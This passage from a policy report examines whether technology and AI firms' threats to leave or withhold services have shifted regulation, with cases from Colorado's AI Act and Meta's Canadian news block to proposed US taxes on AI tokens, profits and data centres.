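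Talk of relocation had little to do with the largest concession in the dispute. OpenAI made that concession in May 2025, four months before the Journal's report, when it agreed that the nonprofit would keep control of the new company. It is unknown whether Bonta would have asked for more if he had been sure that OpenAI would stay. The memorandum refers to the thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year that OpenAI brings to California, and states that the agreement makes it "now able to expand" there. A promise to grow in return for approval is similar to a threat to leave, since both make the firm's presence depend on how the state treats it.

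### Colorado's AI Act, 2024–2026

Colorado's 2024 law targeted discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Developers of the software and companies using it had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Companies using it also needed a risk management programme and yearly impact assessments. The law mattered more to employers, lenders and their software suppliers than to frontier AI firms.

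Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law despite expressing "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* recounts that many in the technology industry warned that companies would avoid doing business in the state. By the spring of 2026, more than 300 business leaders were arguing that regulation in general was pushing companies out. Blake Scholl, head of the aircraft developer Boom Supersonic, said that Texas and North Carolina would love to have his company and that "we might leave". PYMNTS links his complaint to regulatory delays in Boom's projects, which are a different problem from an anti-discrimination law.

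Palantir did leave, announcing in a one-sentence post on X on 17 February 2026 that it had moved its headquarters to Miami. It had not warned Denver's mayor, according to CBS News, and it gave no reason. It therefore does not seem to have used the move to bargain over the law, at least in public.

Palantir's new headquarters was at first a co-working space in Aventura, 17 miles north of downtown Miami, according to Bloomberg Law's *Palantir Decamps to Miami Co-Working Space in Surprise Move* (2026). Colorado Politics' *Palantir moves HQ from Denver to Miami* (2026) reported that it was unclear when the move was announced what would happen to the company's Denver office and staff. The Common Sense Institute, a research group, later counted 87 Palantir employees in Denver, including five top executives, according to KOAA's *Palantir's departure will mean economic pain for Colorado, new report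 says*.

Rutledge's *Colorado Regulatory Climate Draws Scrutiny After Palantir Relocates Headquarters to Florida* blamed Colorado's AI law for the move. Her evidence is a risk factor in Palantir's annual report that describes the law as new state oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, but that passage doesn't explain the move. The risk factors also include protests by activists, who had targeted the Denver headquarters over the past year because of Palantir's work for immigration authorities, according to the Miami Herald's *Anti-ICE protests were a 'risk factor' for tech firm*. The report's main passage on AI names the EU, not Colorado, as a place where AI laws could create liability. Florida also has no personal income tax, which could matter a lot to executives with large shareholdings.

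The AI law may have played some part, although the move did not take Palantir's Colorado business out of its reach.

xAI did the most to stop Colorado's AI law, and it sued instead of threatening to leave. It argued in April 2026 that the law was unconstitutional, and the US Justice Department joined the case on its side. On 27 April a federal magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing the law, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*. Legislators introduced a replacement four days later, and Governor Polis signed it on 14 May.

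Colorado conceded a great deal. It first moved the law's start from February to June 2026, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes, then repealed the law before it took effect. The replacement drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk programmes and the yearly assessments. It still requires companies to tell people when software influences an important decision about them, explain a bad outcome within 30 days and offer a human review where commercially reasonable, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026).

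The court order explains why legislators hurried better than it explains what they passed. The recommendations behind the new law came from a working group that Polis had convened the previous autumn, before Palantir moved. Legislators had also tried and failed to amend the old law in 2025. Warnings about departures probably helped to keep up the pressure, but Colorado also had a reluctant governor, a hostile federal government and a lawsuit it might have lost, any of which could have led to a weaker law.

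The replacement law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but the state may not be able to enforce it then. Colorado adopted the detailed regulations in late November 2026, and xAI has 28 days from their adoption to ask the court to block the law. The attorney general can't enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on that request, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026).

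### Minnesota, 2026

xAI used the same approach in a newer dispute. Minnesota has banned AI tools that turn ordinary pictures of people into realistic nude images, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that it restricted free speech. The judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. xAI has appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, and Minnesota has conceded nothing.

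For a firm in xAI's position, suing makes more sense than moving, because the ban applies to any firm offering the feature in Minnesota, wherever it is based. The firm could switch off the feature there, much as other companies have withheld products from Europe, but winning in court would let it keep both the feature and the customers. A lawsuit is also cheap compared with moving or withdrawing the feature, and a firm that loses one doesn't have to carry out a threat to leave.

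### What the four cases have in common

| Case | Talk of leaving | What the firm did | What the government gave up | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2023 | Altman said OpenAI might cease operating | Reversed within two days, kept lobbying, opened an EU office | Automatic high-risk status for general-purpose models | Earlier lobbying, including by Google and Microsoft; pressure from member states |
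| SB 1047, 2024 | OpenAI and investors predicted that people or developers would go | Lobbied and stayed | The bill itself; a lighter law followed a year later | Newsom's doubts about the design; Anthropic's requests |
| OpenAI's restructuring, 2025 | Press reported private talk of moving | Denied having plans, signed an agreement and stayed | Its objection to the restructuring, in return for conditions | OpenAI's concession on nonprofit control |
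| Colorado AI Act, 2024–2026 | Business leaders warned of departures | Palantir moved its headquarters; xAI sued | Most of the original duties | The lawsuit, federal pressure, a reluctant governor |

Four cases are too few to show how often talk of leaving works, and they are not independent, since OpenAI was involved in three. The table also covers only talk that became public. It may miss the most successful threats, because a firm that privately persuades a minister to drop a proposal leaves little trace. It may also miss companies that quietly decided never to open an office in Colorado.

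The government conceded something in every case, but each concession had other causes, and nobody can observe what officials would have done if no one had mentioned leaving. Timing helps separate the causes in a few cases. Parliament's separate category for foundation models came before Altman's remark, and Colorado's working group came before Palantir's move, so neither was a response to those events. Newsom's veto followed months of both warnings and other objections, so its timing doesn't show which influenced him.

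None of these rules would have cost a frontier AI firm more than a small fraction of its revenue, so a firm had little reason to leave. The cases are therefore weak evidence of what firms would do if a government taxed them heavily or stopped them from releasing their best models.

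## What happened when technology firms withdrew services

Altman dropped his threat within two days, but other technology firms have carried theirs out. Google closed a service in Spain, Facebook blocked news in Australia and later in Canada, and Uber and Lyft left the Texan city of Austin. In every case except Austin, the firm removed one service and kept its main business running, so most of these are closer to withholding than to market withdrawal.

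### Google News in Spain

Google News shows headlines and short extracts from news sites, with links to the full articles. In 2014 Spain passed a law that made such services pay for the extracts and gave publishers no way to opt out, according to Engadget's *Google News returns to Spain after a seven-year absence*. Google closed the Spanish edition on 16 December, just before the law took effect, saying that the service would not be profitable. That was plausible, since Google News carried no advertising. Google kept its search engine, which carried advertising, running in Spain.

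Spanish news sites lost readers when Google News closed in Spain. The economists Joan Calzada and Ricard Gil compared daily visits to 50 Spanish outlets with visits to French and Italian ones, whose readers still had Google News. Spanish outlets lost between 8% and 14% of their visits, and some advertising revenue, according to VoxEU's *News aggregators and the reform of the copyright legislation in Europe*. Regional and sports sites lost the most, and national newspapers lost little. The association of large newspapers had lobbied for the fee, but smaller publishers bore most of the losses.

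Athey, Mobius and Pal (2021), in *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*, followed individual readers instead. After the closure, people who had used Google News read about 20% less news than similar people who hadn't, and viewed 10% fewer pages on publishers' own sites. These results fit only roughly with Calzada and Gil's. Many readers never used Google News, so a 10% fall among its users should have reduced the sites' total traffic by less than 10%. But Calzada and Gil counted visits rather than pages, and someone who arrives from Google News may read one article and leave.

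Germany let publishers waive payment for extracts. From October 2014, Google avoided paying by showing full extracts only from publishers that did so. More than 200 refused at first but soon agreed. In *What Do News Aggregators Do?*, Calzada and Gil found that outlets that had refused did not lose a significant share of visits on average, but those of Axel Springer, the publisher of *Bild*, lost 8%.

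Google News reopened in Spain on 22 June 2022, seven and a half years after it closed. In November 2021, Spain had replaced its 2014 law with one based on an EU copyright directive. Reuters reported in *Google News reopens in Spain after eight year shutdown* (2022) that publishers could now negotiate with Google individually. The new law also lets services show very short extracts without permission. Google got most of what it wanted, but the closure may not be why Spain changed the law, because every EU country had to adopt the directive.

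### Facebook and news in Australia

In early 2021 Australia was about to pass a law, the News Media Bargaining Code, that would make Google and Facebook negotiate payments to publishers. If the talks failed, an arbitrator would set the terms. Google threatened to switch off its search engine in Australia, then signed deals and stayed. Facebook (now Meta) blocked news on 18 February. The block also hid the pages of health departments, charities and emergency services. Facebook called this a mistake, though whistleblowers later alleged that it was deliberate.

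Five days later Facebook agreed to restore news in return for amendments. One required the minister to consider a platform's existing deals with publishers before applying the code to it. Both companies signed deals, and the government never applied the code to either, so no arbitrator set a price. Publishers were paid, but the payments would continue only as long as the platforms chose to make them.

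Meta declined to renew its agreements in 2024. If the government had then applied the code, Meta could have blocked news again and owed nothing. Parliament closed that gap on 20 August 2026 by passing the News Bargaining Incentive. It charges large search and social media companies 2.5% of their Australian advertising revenue whether or not they carry news, according to Stan (2026) in *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*. It applies to companies with more than A$250 million of that revenue.

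A platform can cancel the charge by signing deals with at least eight Australian news businesses. Each dollar it pays a large publisher reduces the charge by A$1.50, and each dollar it pays a smaller one by A$2, but no single deal can offset more than a quarter of the total. A platform with A$1 billion in Australian advertising revenue would owe A$25 million, or could instead pay large publishers about A$16.7 million.

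Under Australia's new law, blocking news no longer saves a platform money, and Meta could escape the charge only by giving up most of its Australian advertising business. The government expects publishers to receive A$200–250 million a year through deals, or A$350–400 million if the platforms pay the charge, according to ChannelNews' *Australia Passes New Law To Make Tech Giants Pay For News*. Meta calls the scheme a "discriminatory tax". The law doesn't cover AI platforms, according to AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026), so an AI firm owes nothing under it when its chatbot summarises news for Australians.

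### Meta and Google in Canada

Canada's Online News Act, which became law in June 2023, copied Australia's first design. Like that design, it covered only platforms that made news available, so a platform could avoid it by removing news. Meta and Google both threatened to remove Canadian news, according to GZERO Media's *Meta’s news ban in Canada has led to a media disaster*.

Meta responded to Canada's Online News Act by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in August 2023, but Google settled. It agreed to pay C$100 million a year, rising with inflation, and in October 2024 the Canadian broadcasting regulator exempted it from the act for five years (BNN Bloomberg, *Google exempt from Online News Act for five years*, 2024). The government had earlier estimated that Google might owe C$172 million a year, so Google's threat to withdraw probably won it a discount. The settlement also fixed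 the amount Google would pay, which mattered because the company had objected to unlimited liability.

Meta's news block in Canada hurt publishers far more than it hurt Meta. Parker, Park and colleagues (2024), in *When journalism is turned off*, tracked Facebook pages and groups from June to December 2023. National outlets lost about 64% of their engagement (reactions, comments and shares), and local outlets about 85%. In 589 groups devoted to politics or local communities, people posted and reacted as much as before.

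Members of the political groups had started posting screenshots of articles, which together drew as much engagement as the links had. People still wanted to discuss the news on Facebook, so Meta kept their attention while publishers lost the clicks. The groups are therefore weaker evidence than they seem for Meta's claim that news is worth little to it.

*Old News, New Reality* (Parker, Ross and colleagues, 2024) found that a year after Meta blocked news in Canada, 212 of the 713 local outlets that had been active on social media had stopped posting, though they had not necessarily closed. *The News Canadians Actually See* (Lavigne, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared the six months before the block with the six months after it and found that engagement across all platforms fell by 89% in rural areas and 48% in large cities. The paper notes that three big owners of local newspapers were in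 financial trouble or up for sale in the same period, so Meta caused only part of the decline.

Engagement on social media is also a poor guide to how many people read a newspaper. According to estimates cited in Pixel Envy's *Meta Restricted News in Canada One Year Ago*, website traffic in June 2024 was down 6.7% from a year earlier at the public broadcaster CBC, down 27.8% at the *Toronto Star* and up 20.4% at the *National Post*. These rough figures suggest that large outlets with well-known websites kept most of their readers. The *River Valley Sun*, a small local paper, had no website and posted its articles directly on Facebook. Its online traffic disappeared almost overnight, according to the Reuters Institute's *In Canada's battle with Big Tech, smaller publishers are caught*.

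Meta was still blocking news in mid-November 2026, although the two sides may have come close to a settlement. Politico, citing one unnamed official, reported that Meta had offered to restore news, seek commercial deals with publishers and fund two jobs at the body that distributes Google's money, in return for an exemption from the act. According to Global News' *Talks with Meta ‘confidential’ following reports of possible deal, Miller says*, the offer was part of wider trade talks with the United States, which collapsed in August, and the minister responsible refused to discuss the offer. Meta's head of policy in Canada said early in November that she hoped to restore news by the end of the year.

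MediaPolicy.ca's *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026), a commentary hostile to Meta, argues that under the reported terms Meta would pay nothing for news on its platforms and would choose which publishers to pay for material in its AI products. If those terms are accurate, Meta would have outlasted the law. Publishers doubt that Meta really thinks news has little value. Karadeglija's *Canadian news publishers worried about Meta's new terms of service* (2026) reports that the head of the Canadian Association of Broadcasters pointed to an "obvious contradiction" in October 2026, after Meta published terms that seemed to let it gather material from publishers' websites. Meta replied that the terms covered only its advertising and business products.

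### Uber and Lyft in Austin

In December 2015 Austin's city council required ride-hailing companies to check their drivers' fingerprints. Uber and Lyft forced a referendum and spent more than $8 million on the campaign. On 7 May 2016 voters kept the requirement by 56% to 44%, and two days later both companies shut down their apps in Austin.

The companies said that fingerprinting was slow and discouraged people from becoming drivers. But Uber's drivers in New York already gave fingerprints, and Uber kept operating in Houston under a similar rule. New York was worth far more to Uber than Austin was. Precedent probably mattered too, since accepting defeat in a public vote would have encouraged other cities to hold one. The companies also had reason to think that leaving would work, because they had left San Antonio in 2015 and returned within months, after the city made fingerprinting voluntary.

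Austin didn't give way, and smaller companies such as Fasten and Fare moved in. Local technology entrepreneurs also set up a nonprofit service called RideAustin. Robert Hampshire of the University of Michigan led a survey of people affected by the shutdown. For the kind of trip they had last taken with Uber or Lyft, about 42% had switched to another ride-hailing service and about 41% to a private car.

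Uber and Lyft won in the state legislature instead. In May 2017 Texas replaced cities' ride-hailing rules with state rules that required background checks but not fingerprints. Both companies returned on 29 May, the day the governor signed the law. Fare left Austin soon afterwards, and RideAustin closed in 2020.

The city could not stop the state, because Texas can overrule its cities on almost anything. AI firms that dislike a state's law can likewise turn to the federal government, as xAI did when the Justice Department joined its case against Colorado. No higher government can overrule a national government in this way, though a firm's home government can put pressure on it.

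### ChatGPT in Italy

OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy in response to a regulator's order, not as a threat. At the end of March 2023, the Italian data protection authority told OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It said OpenAI hadn't told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train models, and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI couldn't run the chatbot in Italy without processing users' data, so it blocked access from the country.

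OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy four weeks later. It had expanded its privacy notice, added a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training, and started asking Italian users to confirm their age. None of these changes required it to retrain a model. Italy's data protection authority left the harder question, whether the original training had been lawful, to a longer investigation. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, and the company appealed.

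David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky measured the disruption by tracking the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while Italians made more use of tools that disguise a user's location. The economic damage was therefore smaller than it first appeared, but the order also protected fewer people's data than the authority intended.

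### Products that reach the EU late

Firms withhold new services much more often than they make withdrawals like these, and they usually blame regulation. Sometimes the timing supports them. Meta launched Threads, its rival to Twitter, in about 100 countries in July 2023 but didn't bring it to the EU until December, citing uncertainty about new European rules. Britain got Threads on the first day, although its privacy law was almost the same as the EU's, so ordinary privacy law can't explain the delay. The more likely reason is the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that includes restrictions on how the largest platforms combine personal data from different services, because Threads accounts were built on Instagram accounts.

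In June 2024, Apple said it would hold back three features in the EU, including its set of AI tools, Apple Intelligence, because of the Digital Markets Act. It argued that the act might force it to open its systems to rivals in ways that would weaken privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said the decision showed Apple knew that its AI tools would shut out competitors.

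Apple Intelligence reached iPhones in the EU at the end of March 2025, five months after it reached American ones. Language explains much of that wait. The first version worked only in English, and the update that brought it to the EU also introduced French, German, Italian and Spanish worldwide, so a German who wanted it in German would have waited just as long without the Digital Markets Act. Language doesn't explain why Apple was still withholding iPhone Mirroring, which lets people control a phone from a Mac, from the EU at the end of 2025.

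In July 2024 Meta said it wouldn't release in the EU its next models that could handle images, because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. The underlying dispute seems to have been about privacy, not the AI Act. A month earlier the Irish regulator had asked Meta to postpone training on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta began that training in May 2025, but the licence for Llama 4, released the month before, still barred people living in the EU and companies based there from using the model directly. They could use products that others had built with it, so the restriction mostly affected European developers, who had to use other models while American competitors could sell Llama products to European customers.

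Firms that sell access to their models have more to lose from withholding them, and the delays have mostly affected new products, not the main models. OpenAI's video generator Sora reached the EU, Britain and Switzerland at the end of February 2025, almost three months after most other countries. The EU's AI Act can't fully explain that delay, because Britain had no equivalent law. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, reached Europeans and Americans on the same day in August 2025. Europeans lost access to Anthropic's two newest models in June 2026 because of an order from the American government.

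A firm that releases a product late rarely says how much of the delay comes from legal work and how much from a shortage of computing power, missing translations or a decision to serve Americans first. Blaming a law has no downside for the firm and may help to weaken the law.

### Why some withdrawals last

| Withdrawal | How long | What the firm kept there | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google News, Spain | Seven and a half years | Search and its advertising | New law based on an EU directive |
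| Facebook news, Australia | About a week | The rest of Facebook | Government amended its bill |
| Meta news, Canada | More than three years so far | The rest of Facebook and Instagram | Still blocked in mid-November 2026 |
| Uber and Lyft, Austin | About a year | Nothing in the city, but the rest of Texas | State overruled the city |
| ChatGPT, Italy | Four weeks | Almost nothing | OpenAI changed its service |
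| Threads, EU | Five months | Facebook and Instagram | Meta launched an adapted version |

The longest withdrawals involved services that were peripheral to the firm's business. Google could close a news page and Meta could drop news links while their advertising revenue continued, so neither was under much pressure to return. OpenAI had little in Italy besides ChatGPT and could restore it by making inexpensive changes, which it did within weeks. A peripheral service can also return quickly if the government makes concessions, as happened in Australia.

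Uber and Lyft had little profit to lose by leaving a single city. They could also wait for the Texas legislature, which meets in regular session only every other year and was due back in January 2017. A firm that expects a friendlier government soon can withdraw and wait instead of complying with a rule it would otherwise accept.

Substitutes make it easier for a government to hold out when a firm withdraws. New ride-hailing services helped Austin do so, whereas Canada's local newspapers had nothing comparable to Facebook and pressed the government for help. A firm that leaves also risks losing its customers to substitutes for good. In Austin, though, most customers came back and the replacements failed, which gives large firms some reason to think they can leave a market and recover it later.

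Fear of setting a precedent best explains why Meta paid in Australia but not in Canada. Canada modelled its law on Australia's, and by 2023 California legislators were considering their own bill, and Meta threatened to remove news there too. Each payment made further laws of this kind more likely. A frontier AI firm would face a similar choice if one country demanded payment for training data, because dozens of others could demand the same.

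If a rule applies only to a feature that a firm can remove cheaply, the firm may remove it, and a government that wanted payment gets none. Australia's redesigned law offers a way to prevent this by charging the firm on its whole local revenue, so the firm can't avoid paying by removing the feature. With a safety rule, however, removal may be what the government wants. For example, if xAI switched off its image-editing feature in Minnesota, the state's ban would have worked.

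## Taxes on AI firms and their owners

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, made the familiar case against taxing AI in June 2026. "If you start to tax it, you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere," he said, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). How easily it could go elsewhere depends on what is taxed. A firm can report its profits in another country without moving any employees, and a founder can move abroad. Building a data centre abroad is harder, and a firm's customers stay where they are, which is what Australia's new charge on platforms relies on.

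### The proposals of 2026

Members of Congress proposed many kinds of AI tax in 2026, but none had become law by late November. In August, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill that would tax large AI companies on the value of the tokens they sell or on their AI revenue, whichever is higher. The money would pay for public jobs in areas such as housing and child care, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). The rates would be 2% of token value and 3% of revenue while unemployment is 5% or less, and would increase with higher unemployment, Osmonbekov reported in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026).

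Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona proposed a 5% tax on digital advertising revenue, a 50% tax on excess profits and a tax on AI use, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. His proposed fund would start with $30 billion from the Treasury, which it would repay over time. His office didn't immediately say how much the taxes would raise, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants AI companies to hand over half their shares. Three other Democrats, Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Warner and Representative Andrea Salinas, targeted data centres.

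*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper, lists many more options, from water fees for data centres to a tax on layoffs. It doesn't recommend one, although Ramzanali spoke in favour of Casar's job programme when the bill came out. In *The future of tax policy*, a Brookings Institution article, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) favour taxing AI services when consumers buy them and oppose taxing robots, chips and other equipment, because that would discourage investment. Korinek had an unpaid seat on an Anthropic advisory council. Their argument is about productivity, but considering mobility leads to much the same ranking, since a firm can install its next chips somewhere else while consumers stay where they are.

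| What the tax falls on | What would have to move to escape it | Main proposal | Rate | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profits | The place where the firm reports them | Kelly | 50% of excess profits | No estimate |
| Advertising revenue from local users | The users | Kelly | 5% | No estimate |
| Tokens or AI revenue | The customers | Casar | 2% of token value or 3% of revenue at first | No estimate |
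| Data-centre revenue | The data centre | Wyden | Low single digits, not yet set | No estimate |
| Data-centre investment | The data centre | Warner | Ends an immediate write-off | $29.9 billion over ten years |
| Data-centre electricity | The data centre | Salinas | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | $1.76 billion a year |
| Company shares | The company's legal seat, in advance | Sanders | 50%, once | $7 trillion, by his estimate |
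| Founders' wealth | The founder's home | Proposition 40 in California | 5%, once | $100 billion (backers) or about $30 billion (critics) |

### Profits

A firm can shift profits abroad by selling a foreign subsidiary the rights to whatever earns them. Suppose an American AI firm sells an Irish subsidiary the right to use its model outside the United States. The subsidiary then collects subscriptions from Brazil and Germany, and the profit appears in Ireland, although the researchers and computers are still in California. Tax law requires the two companies to use the price that unrelated companies would agree on. But nobody sells the rights to a frontier model on an open market, so the firm can defend a low price and inspectors struggle to prove that it should have been higher.

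Apple's Irish subsidiaries once paid a tax rate as low as 0.005% on its European profits, according to *Global tax reform is the key to a fair AI economy*, an opinion article in DT Next. The European Union eventually made Apple pay Ireland €13 billion in back taxes. The article expects OpenAI and Anthropic to be able to copy Apple's tax methods.

In 2021 more than 130 countries also backed a global minimum tax of 15% for groups with at least €750 million in yearly revenue, calculated separately for each country where a group reports profits. If the Irish subsidiary were instead in a country that taxed its $1 billion profit at 5%, the shortfall would be $100 million. That country could collect the $100 million itself. If it didn't, the parent company's home country could, and if neither did, other countries where the group operates could.

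The minimum tax exempts profit equal to a share of a group's payroll and physical assets in each country, eventually 5% of each. At that rate, a firm with $10 billion of data centres in a low-tax country could exempt $500 million of profit. Firms therefore have much less to gain from moving profits on paper, but they still have some incentive to move physical assets.

In January 2026 the participating countries also agreed to exempt groups with American parents from the top-up taxes that other countries charge on profits reported elsewhere, partly because the United States has its own tax on foreign profits. Low-tax countries can still charge their own top-up on profits reported within their borders, as Ireland does. A frontier AI firm that moved its parent company to Canada would lose the exemption and come under Canada's version of the rules.

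The move might not end the firm's American taxes either. Under a 2004 law, if an American company creates a foreign parent and the company's old shareholders own at least 80% of the new group, the United States generally still taxes the parent as an American company. The main exception is for groups that already have at least a quarter of their staff, assets and income in the new country.

For now, frontier AI firms don't need to shift profits, because most have none. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Anthropic made an operating profit in the spring of 2026, but American companies can use past losses to offset up to 80% of later taxable income. Kelly's excess-profits tax would raise nothing from a company in this position.

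The larger technology firms are profitable but pay little tax. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, according to figures Ramzanali cites from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a left-leaning research group. He also cites its estimates that Microsoft's effective tax rate was 2.4% and Amazon's 1.4%, against a legal rate of 21%. One reason is that recent law lets firms deduct more of their investment immediately. American pre-tax corporate profits rose by 30% in a year while corporate tax receipts collapsed, according to Hindustan Times' *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world’s fiscal crunch*. Deductions that Congress approved have already removed much of the tax revenue that a treasury might fear losing to Ireland.

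Sanders would avoid the problem of missing profits by taxing the company itself. Under his bill, any AI company with at least $200 million in yearly receipts would issue new shares until the government owned half of it, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026). The government would then pay out 5% of the shares' average value each year. Sanders expects the shares to be worth $7 trillion, so the payout would be $350 billion, or about $1,000 per American per year, not per month as in the headline.

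A $7 trillion fund would require taxed companies worth $14 trillion, so the tax would have to cover established firms like Nvidia, which Reason says the bill does. Reason also objects that the tax would lower the company valuations used in the estimate. A company could try to leave before the bill passed, but the 2004 law shows that Congress can disregard a move of its legal seat. The tax would probably do more to discourage people from founding AI companies in the United States than to drive existing ones out.

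### Revenue from local users

Several countries stopped waiting for a way to tax the profits of foreign technology firms and taxed their local revenue instead. Since April 2020 Britain has charged 2% on what large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users. The tax covers groups with more than £500 million of revenue from these services worldwide and more than £25 million in Britain. According to the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, it raised £358 million in its first year, about 30% more than the government had forecast, and five groups paid 90% of it. By 2024–25 it was raising about £800 million a year. France has charged 3% since 2019, and the yearly revenue from its tax grew from about €280 million to about €750 million in 2024.

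No large platform left either country because of the tax. A search engine that makes 30p of profit on each pound of revenue in Britain would lose 2p by staying and 30p by leaving. The decision would be harder for a business with very thin margins, so Britain lets such firms calculate the tax in a different way that lowers their bill.

The firms passed much of the tax on to their customers. Amazon raised the fees it charges independent sellers in France by 3% in October 2019, and those in Britain by 2% in September 2020. Google added 2% to bills for advertisements shown in Britain from November 2020 and in France from May 2021. Apple left prices in its app store unchanged and took the tax out of the sum it shares with developers. Britain's tax doesn't cover goods that Amazon sells itself, so the higher fees fell on small businesses that compete with Amazon on its site.

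Adding a tax to customers' invoices doesn't determine its incidence, the economists' term for who ends up bearing it. Google sells advertisements by auction, so an advertiser with a fixed budget of £1,000 might respond to a 2% fee by bidding about 2% less, in which case Google would bear most of the tax. Amazon's sellers pay a set fee and can't bid it down, though some can raise their prices. In 2019, before France's tax took effect, the accounting firm Deloitte studied it for the technology industry, which had an interest in the result. Deloitte predicted that large digital companies would bear about 5% of the tax and that consumers and businesses using the platforms would bear the rest.

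A firm that passes a tax on to its customers is less likely to leave, because it loses only the sales that the higher price drives away. But passing the tax on also disappoints voters who wanted the technology firms to pay. Maryland tried to hide this by forbidding companies to list its digital advertising tax as a separate charge on invoices, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that the ban violated the right to free speech.

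A government that adopts a digital services tax therefore has little reason to fear that the firms will leave. The main deterrent has been retaliation by the United States, which led Canada to drop its tax in 2025. The existing laws may also not cover AI, because they apply only to the services they list. A monthly chatbot subscription isn't clearly a search engine, a social network or a marketplace, so a country would probably have to rewrite its law to tax OpenAI's main product.

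### Tokens

Casar's tax would work much like a digital services tax, but on AI. On the rough figures given earlier, Anthropic's revenue from American customers was about $10.9 billion in the first half of 2026. At 3%, it would have owed about $330 million, even though it made an operating loss. Moving its headquarters abroad wouldn't reduce the bill as long as the tax applied to foreign sellers too.

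If a token tax didn't cover foreign providers, American customers could avoid it by buying from them. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, lists this among the main objections to token taxes and quotes Palmer Luckey, a defence entrepreneur, calling the idea a tax on American companies that makes foreign products more attractive. A law can cover foreign sellers, as the digital services taxes do, but collecting the money is harder, especially from a small provider with no American assets. Collection would be easier for foreign purchases by large businesses, because Congress could make the businesses pay the tax themselves.

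Open-weight models create a similar gap, since a company that runs a free Chinese model on its own computers doesn't buy any tokens. Casar's bill would tax the company using the model, but only if the company uses it to cut the cost of its workforce, which would be difficult to prove. A hospital that installed a model and then hired fewer clerks than planned could say it would have hired fewer anyway.

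Casar's tax is a percentage of the value of tokens, so it would stay in proportion to their price as prices fall. The newsletter reports that token prices have fallen roughly 200-fold a year for two years running. If that continued for another year, a fixed tax of 10 cents per million tokens would go from 1% of a $10 price to twice the price. Revenue from a percentage tax would fall with prices, though, unless people used far more tokens.

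Token taxes of up to 10% have some support in the industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested 3% in 2025, and Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, has said his company would be willing to pay 10%. DuckDuckGo buys tokens, so the tax would cost it something, but its larger competitors would pay far more.

Korinek and Lockwood would exempt business customers, for the same reason that sales taxes usually do. If a software company pays tax on the tokens it uses, then sells its product to a bank that also pays tax on AI services, the bank's customers end up paying tax on tax. But Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, so the exemption would remove most of its sales from the tax. Lawmakers would have to choose between raising that revenue and avoiding tax on tax.

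Lawmakers would also have to choose between raising money and slowing automation, because a tax high enough to save jobs would reduce the AI use being taxed, while one too low to change AI use won't save many jobs. Tax economists Tracy Gordon and Elena Patel argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that the debate has moved to which tax to choose before settling what the tax is for. According to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, they expect a specific tax on AI to do far less than its supporters hope and would prefer broader changes to how the United States taxes capital. Casar's rising rate partly addresses this, since the tax would stay low unless unemployment rose.

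### Electricity and data centres

Senator Rounds's warning applies best to taxes on data centres, because firms choose where to build them. Salinas would charge 1 cent for each kilowatt-hour used by data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity. Her estimate of $1.76 billion a year implies that they use 176 billion kilowatt-hours. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated the same amount for 2023, so the tax would probably raise more now. A 100-megawatt data centre running at full power all year would owe about $8.8 million. Such a centre costs several billion dollars to build, including its chips, so very few firms would go abroad to avoid the tax.

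Warner's bill would cost firms more. A company can now deduct the full cost of new servers from its taxable profit at once, but the bill would make AI data centres spread the deduction over several years. On $1 billion of servers, the deduction saves $210 million in tax either way, but spreading that saving over five years makes it worth about $35 million less today, at a 10% discount rate. *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026), an article by the law firm Akin, gives an estimate of $29.9 billion for the bill over ten years.

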